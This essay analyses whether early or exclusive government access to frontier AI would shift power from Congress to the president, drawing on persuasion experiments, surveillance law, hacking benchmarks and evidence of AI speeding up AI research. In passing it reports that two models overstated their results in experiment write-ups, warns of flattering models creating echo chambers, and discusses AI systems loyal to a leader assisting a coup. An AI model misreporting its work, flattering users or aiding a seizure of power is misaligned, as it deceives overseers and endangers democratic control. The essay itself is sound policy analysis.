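Suppose Congress appropriates $2 billion for rural hospitals, and the president tells the White House budget office to withhold the money. Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, a president may withhold money for up to 45 days of congressional session while asking Congress to cancel the funding. If Congress does not agree, the administration must spend the money. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, reports violations and can sue. Suppose also that the White House has an AI model that will go on sale in a month, while Congress has the best model already on sale.

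The White House's lawyers look for a law that permits the delay, and GAO's lawyers look for reasons why it does not. Both search the same public statutes, committee reports and past rulings. The White House's newer model might find an obscure clause sooner, but GAO can check the argument as soon as the White House makes it. The executive has a bigger advantage in facts, because the budget office and the health department hold the emails that explain why the money stopped. Congress does not have those emails, and a better model would not give it access to them.

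The next step is to draft an order to the agency, a message to Congress, and replies to angry letters. Either side's model can write these. AI mostly changes how many the White House can produce. A budget office with a limited staff has to choose which accounts to fight over, but with AI it could hold back money in 500 accounts at once, with a separate legal justification for each. Congress would then need AI to answer them all, though not the newest model.

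The White House also wants to know which senators will object, and which would drop their objections in return for something else. Most of the evidence, such as votes, speeches and the location of hospitals, is public. A small gap between models could matter a great deal here. Pruet and colleagues discuss a planner's horizon, the number of successive decisions whose consequences it can reliably evaluate. Some moves look attractive until their drawbacks appear several steps later. If only one side's horizon reaches that far, it can set traps that the other cannot avoid.

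Budget law contains a trap of this kind. A president who asks Congress to cancel spending fewer than 45 days before the money expires can wait for it to expire. The Trump administration tried this with about $4.9 billion of foreign aid in August 2025, and the Supreme Court let it keep about $4 billion frozen as the deadline passed. Budget experts had argued about this trap for years, so officials did not need a frontier model to find it. A much better planner might find traps that nobody has thought of, but there is no documented case of this.

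Both sides then take the argument to voters, and the hospitals or GAO go to court. Courts reduce the advantage of writing faster because they limit the length of briefs, let each side answer the other, and ask their own questions. If the president loses, the executive still holds the money and can pay slowly. The executive's strongest advantages in such a dispute are holding the money and documents and controlling the timing, all of which presidents had before AI.

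The newer model would matter more if it worked for long periods without supervision. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent on a test of computer tasks, taking about 40 minutes per task in simulations. Its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 percent and took about 75 minutes. As a simplification, each score can be treated as the chance of getting one step right in a job with five consecutive, unchecked steps. The newer model would then finish the job correctly about 20 percent of the time (0.726^5), and the older one about 12 percent (0.657^5). The seven-point gap per step would make the newer model about two-thirds more likely to succeed overall. If a person corrected the work after every step, most of that advantage would disappear, but the corrections would take staff time.

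### Which of Rozenshtein's mechanisms need exclusive access?

The fight over hospital money involves only some of the ways AI could strengthen a president. Rozenshtein's five mechanisms cover more. He does not sort the mechanisms by whether they need exclusive access, but his descriptions allow readers to do so.

| Mechanism | How AI would strengthen the president | What exclusive access would add |
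|---|---|---|
| Emergency powers | Constant AI-enabled attacks justify permanent emergencies | Nothing, since the attackers need strong AI too |
| Full enforcement | Software finds every violation of a law | Little |
| Information dominance | Government messages flood public debate | Some, if opponents cannot answer as well |
| Opaque national security decisions | Systems act too fast and too secretly for oversight | Much in cyberattacks, less elsewhere |
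| Central control of the bureaucracy | Agencies check decisions against the president's preferences | Little |

The emergency argument conflicts with the premise of exclusive access. Rozenshtein counts more than 40 continuing national emergencies and thinks AI will make such emergencies routine, because it will help foreign attackers more than defenders. If only the American executive had powerful AI, it would have less to defend against and a weaker excuse for declaring emergencies.

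By contrast, full enforcement is alarming because Congress set harsh penalties on the assumption that prosecutors would ignore most minor violations. A system that identified every person who overstayed a visa, and generated an enforcement action against each, would make the same law far more severe without a vote. The government would need linked records, legal authority and enough officers, but ordinary software could link the records.

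In Rozenshtein's imagined example of information dominance, a White House system tests different messages on different groups and produces them by the million, while officials press social media companies to make congressional hearings harder to find. Exclusive access would help the president here, because an opposition with equally good AI could produce its own messages. But the opposition still could not put the same pressure on the companies, so exclusive access would be only part of the president's advantage.

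In his example of an opaque security decision, a foreign system probes the American power grid at 3:47 a.m., and within three minutes an American AI has disrupted the attacker's military networks. A duty officer learns of it at 3:51, the president at breakfast, and congressional leaders later from CNN. Speed and classification keep Congress out of this decision, and an older model could also be fast and classified. But a model that can break into networks no other model can would let the executive secretly do things it could not otherwise do at all.

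Rozenshtein said in October 2025 that existing tools could support his mechanisms without artificial general intelligence. By late 2026, anyone could download models as capable as those tools. If he is right about the tools, most of his argument is about a president who uses AI widely, whether or not others have it.

### Cheap readers for old secrets

AI also makes older secret capabilities more useful, because it can read the material that the NSA collected but never had enough people to read. If a first look at a telegram cost 0.04 cents, the price of a cheap model's answer to a hard science question in mid-2026, the 150,000 telegrams that NSA analysts once reviewed each month would cost $60.

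The government can also search records it doesn't need to intercept. Just Security's *Claude and the Constitution*, a set of questions for Congress about surveillance law, quotes two Anthropic executives. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wrote in February 2026 that agencies can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that powerful AI can assemble these scattered records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, told a court that AI could combine millions of public camera feeds to track a whole population in real time. Both men had a stake in the dispute because they were arguing against letting the Defense Department use Claude in such ways, but neither claim depends on their position.

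The law is unsettled on whether an agency needs a warrant to buy phone location records from a data broker. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the FBI had violated the Constitution by getting months of a person's phone location records without a warrant, but it did not decide whether the same rule applies when an agency buys similar records.

Both rules and analysts' time limit such searches. In January 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that its staff had received permission to search location data from American devices five times in two and a half years. That low number reflects the permission requirement as well as a shortage of staff. AI does not remove such a rule, but it makes an administration more likely to want to change it, because each search takes little staff time and the agency can run it on everybody.

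The Defense Department's contract with OpenAI, signed by March 2026, bars "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information and says the system "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance. Just Security asks what surveillance the words "unconstrained" and "intentionally" still allow. It also asks whether the administration has collected or analyzed data about members of Congress, but offers no evidence that it has.

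This reading doesn't require the newest model. Rozenshtein notes that FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers, already uses algorithms to process 600 billion transactions a day. In bulk surveillance, an agency's advantage over Congress comes from the data, the legal authority and the money to run the search, so a few months' lead in models would add little.

Inferring secrets is harder than reading messages, and a lead in AI could matter more for inference. Pruet and colleagues suggest that AI may eventually combine facts that are not secret to approximate what officials said behind closed doors. That would also threaten the executive, since a Senate investigator with a good enough model might work out what a classified program was doing from contracts, job advertisements and flight records. If only the White House had the model, it could infer its opponents' plans while its own stayed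 hidden. Pruet and colleagues present this as an open question, and nobody has shown that current models can make such inferences reliably.

### What a newer model adds to persuasion

Researchers have tested political persuasion more thoroughly than anything else a president might use AI for. Most of their experiments compare AI with people. In a contest with Congress, the president would have a new model and Congress a slightly older one, and fewer results address that comparison.

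*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, using 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model that tried to persuade them, then rated it again. The researchers compared the results with those of people who had no persuasive chat.

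In tests of persuasion, how a company finished training its model mattered more than the model's size. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by about 8.6 points, and the March 2025 version, thought to be the same size, moved them by about 11.8. In a direct comparison, the newer version was 3.5 points ahead. It also beat GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which were thought to be considerably larger. Across all the models, ten times as much computing power in training was associated with only 1.6 points more persuasion.

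That makes exclusive access easier to match. The researchers raised the persuasive effect of a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. At each turn the small model produced at least 12 possible replies, and a second model, a version of GPT-4o, chose the one it predicted would persuade best. The method therefore relied on a larger model, but a congressional campaign could copy it without access to anything secret.

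Hackenburg and colleagues also tested messages tailored to each person's views and background. Tailoring added less than half a point on average, and never more than one. This weakens Rozenshtein's scenario, in which a White House system wins partly by telling each voter a different story. It does less to weaken his point about volume.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared AI models with human campaign videos in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. In August 2025, a video in favor of letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition raised support by about 14 percentage points. Conversations with four AI models raised it by an average of 20 points. They ran a second experiment in November, bringing the total to 19,145 participants, and concluded that recent gains in general ability had made models substantially more persuasive.

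The two experiments only weakly support that conclusion for successive models. Grok 4 was the only model in both, so the other models can be compared against it. On the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 4 beat Grok 4 by 3.2 points in August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is about four months newer, beat it by 6.0 in November. GPT-4.1 trailed Grok 4 by 1.0 point in August, and GPT-5 led it by 3.8 in November. These changes suggest a gain of roughly three to five points per generation. However, the margin of error on each change is up to about five points, and the second experiment used a different design, in which the models always argued against the participant's existing view.

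*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no significant difference between studies of GPT-3-type, GPT-4-type and Claude 3-type models. It included only three to five studies of each type, too few to rule out a moderate gap.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. The researchers paid 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, to prepare and let them choose the issues. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and AI moved them by 4.6 points more. The debaters then spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place, but the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

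The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers made it write at roughly human length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. The most persuasive speakers, human or AI, made the largest number of checkable factual claims, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

Older models can write quickly too, so Congress could get much of this advantage from a model already on the market. The result also suggests that AI would help most in millions of private text conversations with voters, and least where rules limit how much each side can say, as in a legal brief or five minutes of questions at a hearing.

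When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had faded from 12.9 points to 1.9, but a fight over withheld money may end well before then. In the earlier experiments with GPT-4o, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained after a month.

A president may also care more about getting supporters to call their senators than about changing minds. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that a short conversation with an AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 points in the larger of two experiments. The effect was concentrated among people who already agreed with the cause. Results were broadly similar across AI models, and the methods that changed the most opinions were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The least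 effective of eight strategies added 16 points and the most effective added 24, so the researchers suspect that the main difficulty is getting people to have the conversation.

The researchers had paid their participants to talk. In another large experiment, which Nature Asia (2025) summarizes, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect in real politics is uncertain. A president already has an enormous audience, unlike most senators. On present evidence, that difference matters more than a few months' lead in models, though the lead could still matter in a very close vote.

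### Office work and hacking

Epoch AI tested whether models could do its employees' work. According to Stewart, six models tried 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and data center research. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and roughly the information a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent. The best models did well on coding and data analysis but poorly on designing experiments and interpreting results. In November, Hong tested their successors for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its staff, but Fable 5.2 averaged about 82 percent, compared with 65 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra.

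If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's model gained 17 points in about a month, while OpenAI's did not improve. The two newer models scored almost the same on Epoch AI's general index, so models with similar index scores can differ greatly in practical work. Depending on which model it had, an executive with early access could have a substantial advantage in office work for a few weeks, or might have none.

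Open-weight models struggled even on the well-defined tasks. If an administration restricted American models and left Congress with the open ones, Congress would therefore be worse off than a lag of four to seven months implies. But much of the work in a budget fight, such as deciding which of ten legal arguments is worth making, is work that even the leading models did badly.

Ethan Mollick, a business school professor who writes a newsletter, is more impressed. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he calls the model "almost" an artificial general intelligence, which he defines as AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. His definition leaves out dealing with other people, which is most of a White House lobbyist's or committee chair's job. Mollick used Fable 5.2 before its public launch, so Anthropic's early users included at least one professor.

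Hacking gives the clearest evidence that a short lead can matter. Stewart lists scores on Epoch AI's index of hacking and other security skills of 157 for GPT-5.4, from March 2026, and 165 for Mythos Preview, from April. By October the best models had reached 171, so scores rose more between those two models, released about a month apart, than over the next six months. Some of the scores rest on only a few tests, but they suggest that a month's lead matters much more at some times than at others, and nobody can tell in advance when it will matter.

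Hacking also differs from drafting because a small difference in skill can decide whether an attack works at all, whereas a slightly worse memo is still usable. It would be illegal for an executive to use such a model to hack Congress, but the scenario is not far-fetched. In 2014 the CIA's inspector general found that agency employees had improperly accessed files of Senate staff who were investigating the agency's treatment of prisoners. The employees did not need unusual skill, because the CIA had supplied the computer system. A frontier model could extend that kind of access to systems that Congress runs itself.

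### Would the government be able to use it?

Goldsmith's doubts about the government's competence apply more strongly to exclusive access than to AI in general. A department that takes two years to adopt AI will still end up with it. But if an agency gets a model 30 days before the public and needs 60 days to connect it to its files, the public will be using the model first. Something similar happened with GPT-5.6, which reached federal customers after its public release.

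Former Navy secretary Richard Danzig told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the military assimilates it: "if your jaw is wired shut, you can't eat". But adoption is speeding up. Rozenshtein reports that federal uses of generative AI increased ninefold in one year, though that figure counts projects and does not show how much work they do.

Small groups can adopt a new model faster. A dozen White House lawyers or an NSA hacking team could start using it the day it arrived. A short lead is therefore most plausibly useful for a narrow task that a few people can finish within weeks.

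Encoding a president's preferences raises other problems. Goldsmith asked how anyone would train such a model. Rozenshtein suggested feeding it the president's speeches and posts, with more weight on recent ones. Someone in the White House would also show the president a sample of the model's decisions and correct the model when he disagreed. Goldsmith replied that officials learn from deliberation. Agencies bring up facts the president did not know, which may change his mind. A model trained on what he said last year cannot reliably predict what he would think after hearing them.

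Rozenshtein's standard is doing better than distant officials, which is easy for thousands of routine decisions but hard in a foreign crisis. A newer model might guess a president's wishes somewhat better, but there is no right answer if the president has not made up his mind. Exclusive access would do little to improve this mechanism, even if the government were highly competent.

### Secret or everywhere

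The executive cannot easily keep a tool for general office work secret and still get its full benefit, because the tool is most useful when everybody uses it. Satellite photographs could stay inside a small compartment because few officials needed them. A model that drafted regulations, scored asylum claims and answered letters from Congress would have users in every department. If only a tenth of the nearly three million civilian employees used it, nearly 300,000 people would know about it.

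Security clearances would not solve this problem. About four million Americans were eligible to see classified information in 2019, and Snowden had a clearance when he took the NSA's documents.

Exclusive access does not have to be secret, though. The public knew that the United States had nuclear weapons, and in April 2026 it could read about Mythos Preview. An administration could openly give its whole workforce a model that Congress could not have. The executive could still use the model for many kinds of work, but secrecy would no longer protect that advantage, because senators would know about the model and could refuse to fund it until they got it too.

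The Oval Office system that DiNapoli describes could partly avoid this choice. He thinks the bigger change will come from sending information up to one model, whereas Rozenshtein emphasizes sending the president's preferences down. Only the president and perhaps a few aides would use the model, and its work would leave the White House as ordinary memos, talking points and draft orders. An official at the Department of Agriculture who received one could not tell whether a model had written it, or which one.

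A small circle could use a secret model this way on almost any subject, with nobody outside to check the advice against. DiNapoli warns that a model that flatters its user could create a dangerous echo chamber at the highest level of government, and secrecy would make that harder to notice.

The few aides would also be a bottleneck. Ten aides who each reviewed 50 of the model's outputs a day could handle 500 decisions, on anything from hospital funding to a naval deployment. But Rozenshtein guesses that individual rulings, on matters such as Social Security claims and import fees, make up about 99 percent of what the executive does by volume. The White House could not control those rulings through so few people. It would have to put the model in the agencies, where many people would learn of it, or let software make the rulings with hardly anyone involved.

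As long as people do most of that work, an administration will probably keep the newest model for a few hackers, lawyers and advisers, and give everyone else in government roughly what the public can buy.

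## Does the advantage reinforce itself?

A lead of a few months matters little for most office work, but it would matter a great deal if it kept growing. Three feedback loops could make it grow, and arguments about AI and government often treat them as one. In the technical loop, AI speeds up research on the next AI. In the political loop, whoever has the best AI uses it to keep rivals from getting it. In the institutional loop, officials classify what they know about a technology, so only insiders can claim to understand it, and those insiders then decide what else to classify.

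By late 2026 there was real evidence of the technical loop inside AI companies, but not inside the government. The political loop is still mostly a forecast. The institutional loop is old, and governments have had mixed success with it.

### How a lead grows or shrinks

A simple equation shows what each loop would have to do. It is an illustration, and the rates in it are invented.

dL/dt = (a − c)L

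Here *L* is the lead in months, *a* is the rate at which the lead produces further lead, and *c* is the catch-up rate. Suppose *a* is 0.10 a month. A developer that is four months ahead gains another 0.4 months each month, because its better AI makes its researchers faster than everyone else's. If *c* is 0.15 a month, others win back 0.6 months each month through leaks, copying and their own research. The lead shrinks by about 5 percent a month and halves in about 14 months (ln 2 divided by 0.05). If secrecy cuts *c* to 0.05 while *a* stays the same, the lead grows by about 5 percent a month and doubles in about 14 months.

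The table starts from a lead of four months.

| *a* | *c* | Lead after one year | Lead after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.0 months | 4.0 months |
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 7.3 | 13.3 |

The technical loop raises *a*, while the political and institutional loops lower *c*. So even if the technical loop is too weak to produce a growing lead in an open market, it could produce one when secrecy slows everyone else.

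For a spy satellite, *a* was close to zero. CORONA's photographs of Soviet missile sites did not help engineers build a sharper camera. No senator could buy such pictures, so *c* was also close to zero, and the executive's lead over Congress lasted.

Codebreaking is a less clear case. In the Second World War, British codebreakers often guessed part of a message from earlier ones they had read, such as routine weather reports, and used the guess to find that day's key. Reading some messages helped them read more, so *a* was above zero. But the other side could wipe out the gain. In February 1942 the German navy added a fourth rotor to the Enigma cipher machines on its Atlantic submarines, and for about ten months the Allies could hardly read the submarines' messages.

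Governments also used codebreaking to protect their lead in codebreaking. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 100 countries, and they rigged many of the machines. The Washington Post published the full story in 2020. This was an early version of the political loop, but the technical loop stayed weak because people did the research, and reading foreign telegrams did not improve their mathematical ability.

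Much of the evidence on AI is about how fast research is going, which is different from *a*. If every developer's AI doubled the pace of its research, nobody's lead in months would grow. For *a* to be positive, the leader's AI has to help the leader more than the rivals' AI helps them.

The lag of open-weight models gives a crude estimate of *a* minus *c*. Epoch AI's figure for that lag grew by roughly 4 percent a month between October 2025 and May 2026, while AISI's hacking tests showed the lag shrinking. These figures are too rough to show whether the lead was growing or shrinking, but they suggest the two rates were not far apart. The figures cover only models that companies had released.

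### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The best public evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal test results, computing and staffing data, and staff surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain this, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

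The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks. Including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4 times. Most of the tasks have clear answers, unlike much research.

Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. The steady acceleration appears only when Anthropic's internal models are included, so a congressional office that followed every public benchmark could easily have missed it.

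If the pace of overall progress has doubled, the researchers themselves must have sped up much more, because progress comes from more computing power as well as better methods. Cotra (2026), who is at METR but did not work on the assessment, estimates the difference in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Suppose each source used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If computing power still contributes one, methods must now contribute three for the total to rise from two to four. Allowing for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speed-up, Cotra assumes that methods are improving two to three times as fast as before.

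Finding better methods takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic formula that gives the two equal weight, output rises with the square root of labor. Finding methods two to three times as quickly with the same computing power would therefore take four to nine times as much work from researchers. Ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so Cotra guesses that it would take about ten times as much work today. In informal reports, Anthropic's staff estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times.

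Cotra calls the tenfold figure very uncertain, and the staff reports are weak support for it because people are poor judges of their own productivity. Kwa (2026), in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, bases another estimate on Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as before AI. He infers that the company's researchers were working more than twice as fast, but others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

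OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar situation at another company. By mid-August, OpenAI's AI agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of its human researchers, and the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at public prices. But people still chose the projects and judged the results. In more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, a human had to step in at least once. Running time is also a poor measure of useful output, and OpenAI does not expect overall progress to increase as fast as these figures.

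Other evidence suggests AI is still poor at the most original part of the work. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, from October 2026, describes a test in which two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the method.

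The Epoch test is consistent with METR's estimate. An agent that writes code, fixes failed runs and sets up experiments can greatly speed up a researcher who has good ideas, even if it produces few itself. But as the routine work gets faster, the remaining human work increasingly limits the pace of research.

### OpenAI's record and its rival explanations

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports the loss of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, measured on the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, roughly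 seven times as fast.

There is a more ordinary explanation for this than a technical loop taking off. The pseudonymous writer gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI spent two years failing to scale up pretraining, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from about March 2026 in much the same way. The company also had spare computing power by then. The older data fit this account. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart, but also mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact.

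Loss also misses a large part of what makes a model useful. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve in December and pointed out that it leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news summary, reports that OpenAI's loss broke its trend when two indexes of capability did not. According to the summary, METR's hypothesis is that models differ in how well they use additional tokens, the pieces of text they generate while working on a task.

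Reinforcement learning could also explain the speed-up at Anthropic, as the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's scores on Epoch AI's general index began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Nobody credited that speed-up to AI doing research, because the agents of the time were not good enough. Anthropic's scores sped up similarly a year later, perhaps because of the same one-time gain. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* lends this some support, finding that three of four measures of AI ability had sped up at about the time reasoning models arrived.

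OpenAI's loss record is therefore weak evidence for the technical loop, since gw's explanation does not require AI researchers. METR's evidence is stronger, because its team saw private data and allowed for other causes in late 2025. But Anthropic redacted the team's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration since then, so outsiders cannot check whether those reasons rule out nostalgebraist's explanation.

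The same history counts against the idea that a lead compounds. According to nostalgebraist, OpenAI pulled ahead in 2024 and dominated the frontier for a while, but then Anthropic caught up and passed it. OpenAI lost its lead even though it had the better models for research during that time. This happened before agents did much of the work, so it is a weaker guide to the future.

### When would the research accelerate itself?

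AI can speed up research without setting off a runaway process. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026), who also co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, asks whether AI that improves itself would improve faster and faster even if the developer got no more chips. Davidson breaks the process into three steps: better AI does more research labor, which adds to total research effort, which produces better AI.

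An invented example shows why every step matters. Suppose a model that is 1 percent better does 2 percent more research labor. Chips for experiments are scarce, so the extra labor raises total effort by only 0.8 percent, which makes the next model 0.8 percent better. Each round brings a smaller gain than the last, and progress slows unless the developer adds chips or people. If the extra labor raised total effort by 1.2 percent instead, each gain would be bigger than the last, and progress would accelerate even without more chips or people.

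Davidson concluded from METR's findings that better AI adds much more research labor than he had thought. He changed his mind less about whether that labor is enough without more chips. Progress at Anthropic doubled while computing power kept growing at its usual rate, which is evidence against the extreme view that extra labor barely helps. But a shortage of chips might still limit progress to several times today's pace. Some of the best methods may also work only at larger scales that require more computing power. METR foresaw no serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it was not confident, and Anthropic redacted much of that analysis too. Davidson concludes that it "could still go either way".

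Forecasts of the timing vary. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. METR's *Notes*, a collection of the group's rougher work, includes a simple model from February 2026 that predicted 99 percent automation of AI research in about 2032.

Companies have set formal warning thresholds for this. Anthropic has one for automated research, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed it, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. Such thresholds measure developments inside a company, not whether the executive branch is gaining an advantage over Congress.

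### Who gets the benefit?

The technical loop requires control of the chips, the weights and the training, which an agency that only uses a model does not have. The agency can ask the model how to train a better one, but it has no large computing cluster to test the answer and no say in the next training run. Its *a* is about as low as a satellite's. Custody of a copy of the model adds little, because the copy would still fall behind newer models.

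At present the loop may work against the executive. If AI doubles the pace of research at Anthropic, the company gets further ahead of both the NSA and its slower competitors. Holding back a release would not necessarily slow the company down. In August, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research systems. According to OpenAI, the computing power used for one kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent the following week, but work on other models made up about 85 percent of the difference.

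The executive would still get some benefit from early access. If research goes twice as fast, a 30-day preview covers as much progress as a 60-day preview used to, so an agency's head start could become more valuable without getting longer. But that gain comes from the developer's work and would end if the developer stopped sharing its models.

If a president directed a national project, the executive would hold the huge lead that Forethought expects from automated AI research. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies of human-level AI, each working around the clock.

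Centralization would change both rates in the equation. Merging two equal developers would double their researchers and chips, which by Cotra's formula would at best double the research effort, and only once. But the merger would also remove each developer's closest competitor, so *c* would stay lower for as long as the merger lasted. American companies now catch up with one another faster than anyone else does, so the loss of competition would probably matter more than the pooled resources.

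Forethought also argues that exclusive access would make other dangers worse. A head of state could ask the model how to put loyal AI systems into the armed forces, and which of those systems would help with a coup. Forethought therefore advises governments to avoid a single centralized project unless they need one to reduce other risks, and to share the strongest models among several independent groups. It adds that having several equally good companies would not remove the danger, since senior officials could still exploit their position.

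This part of Forethought's case is a forecast about AI much more capable than today's. A government project might also be slower than the companies it replaced, because it would lose their revenue and the pressure of competition. Even so, Forethought identifies the step that would transfer a company's self-reinforcing advantage to the executive, though the United States has taken no such step.

### Using AI to keep others from getting it

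The political loop works only if the executive uses AI to restrict other people's AI. As Leicht points out, earlier inventions gave nobody this power. A printer, for example, could not stop others from printing by producing more pamphlets.

Tracking chips with AI is plausible with current technology. Smugglers leave traces in shipping records, company registrations and trade data, and AI can read far more of these than customs officers can. But someone still has to seize the shipments, often with a foreign government's help, and an American president has no authority over a Chinese company that trains its own model at home.

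An administration with no special access to AI could have imposed the restrictions of 2026. According to Leicht, Anthropic wanted to give more organizations access to Mythos Preview, and the government stopped it. That intervention and the June restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 relied on requests and ordinary legal powers.

Early access did help in one way, by giving officials reasons to act. Leicht expects the NSA's early look at new models to lead to delays. These would begin with briefings about some alarming feature, and each delay would give the agency more time with a model that others lacked. For this version of the loop, the agency would only have to test models and report alarming results, without using AI in any clever way. The alarm over Mythos Preview's hacking ability suggests that this could happen, since it led to much of the policy that followed.

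The June executive order is another example of Leicht's point that part of each restriction stays in place after the rest is withdrawn. David Sacks, a technology investor and prominent Trump adviser on AI, opposed the order's first version. According to Leicht, he won only a short delay and a shorter review period. But one year of such episodes is too little to show a lasting trend.

Companies already slow each other down by keeping secrets. Anthropic described its redactions from METR's assessment as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", which is a direct attempt to keep *c* low for commercial reasons. When Pachocki published OpenAI's loss record, he acknowledged that it gives competitors a clearer picture of the company's position, but he thought shared safety standards mattered more.

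Those standards could weaken the loop. Pachocki proposed that companies agree on limits and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. If the leaders stopped at a limit, followers could catch up. According to Lorica, however, Anthropic has warned that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods. The leader's private knowledge would then keep growing even though its public models had stopped improving.

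### How secrecy creates its own experts

The institutional loop does not depend on advanced technology, and earlier presidents benefited from parts of it. Admiral Crowe and Senator Rockefeller would have been well placed to object, but secrecy gave James Baker a reason to dismiss Crowe and left Rockefeller unable to judge the warrantless wiretapping.

A 1979 court case over an article on how the hydrogen bomb worked shows the loop more fully. In March, a federal judge stopped *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, from publishing the article, which Howard Morland had pieced together from public sources and interviews. Scientists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to Senator John Glenn to complain about the government's handling of the case, and the Energy Department, the agency they were criticizing, classified their letter. The government dropped the case that September, after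 a newspaper published another letter containing much of the information in Morland's article.

Cryptography shows how a self-reinforcing advantage can fail. Within two decades of the academic discoveries of the 1970s, the field had a large community of experts who had never needed the NSA's permission.

The feedback loop has barely begun with AI. Despite the classified benchmark and the secret framework, most of the expertise is still outside the intelligence agencies. Leicht notes that two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, got the job of investigating OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. The civilian testing center, CAISI, also regained a role after seeming close to disappearing.

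But outside AI experts need permission from the companies they study. METR could study Anthropic's research because Anthropic let it in, and Anthropic then decided which evidence the public could see. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress demand the full assessment. If a government took over the leading project, it could shut out both congressional staff and independent evaluators, and make it a crime to disclose what is now a commercial secret.

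Those outsiders would have a harder time than the cryptographers did. Diffie and Hellman needed little more than pencil and paper to discover what the NSA and GCHQ knew. An AI researcher can study an open-weight model from a few months ago, but needs an enormous data center to repeat a frontier training run.

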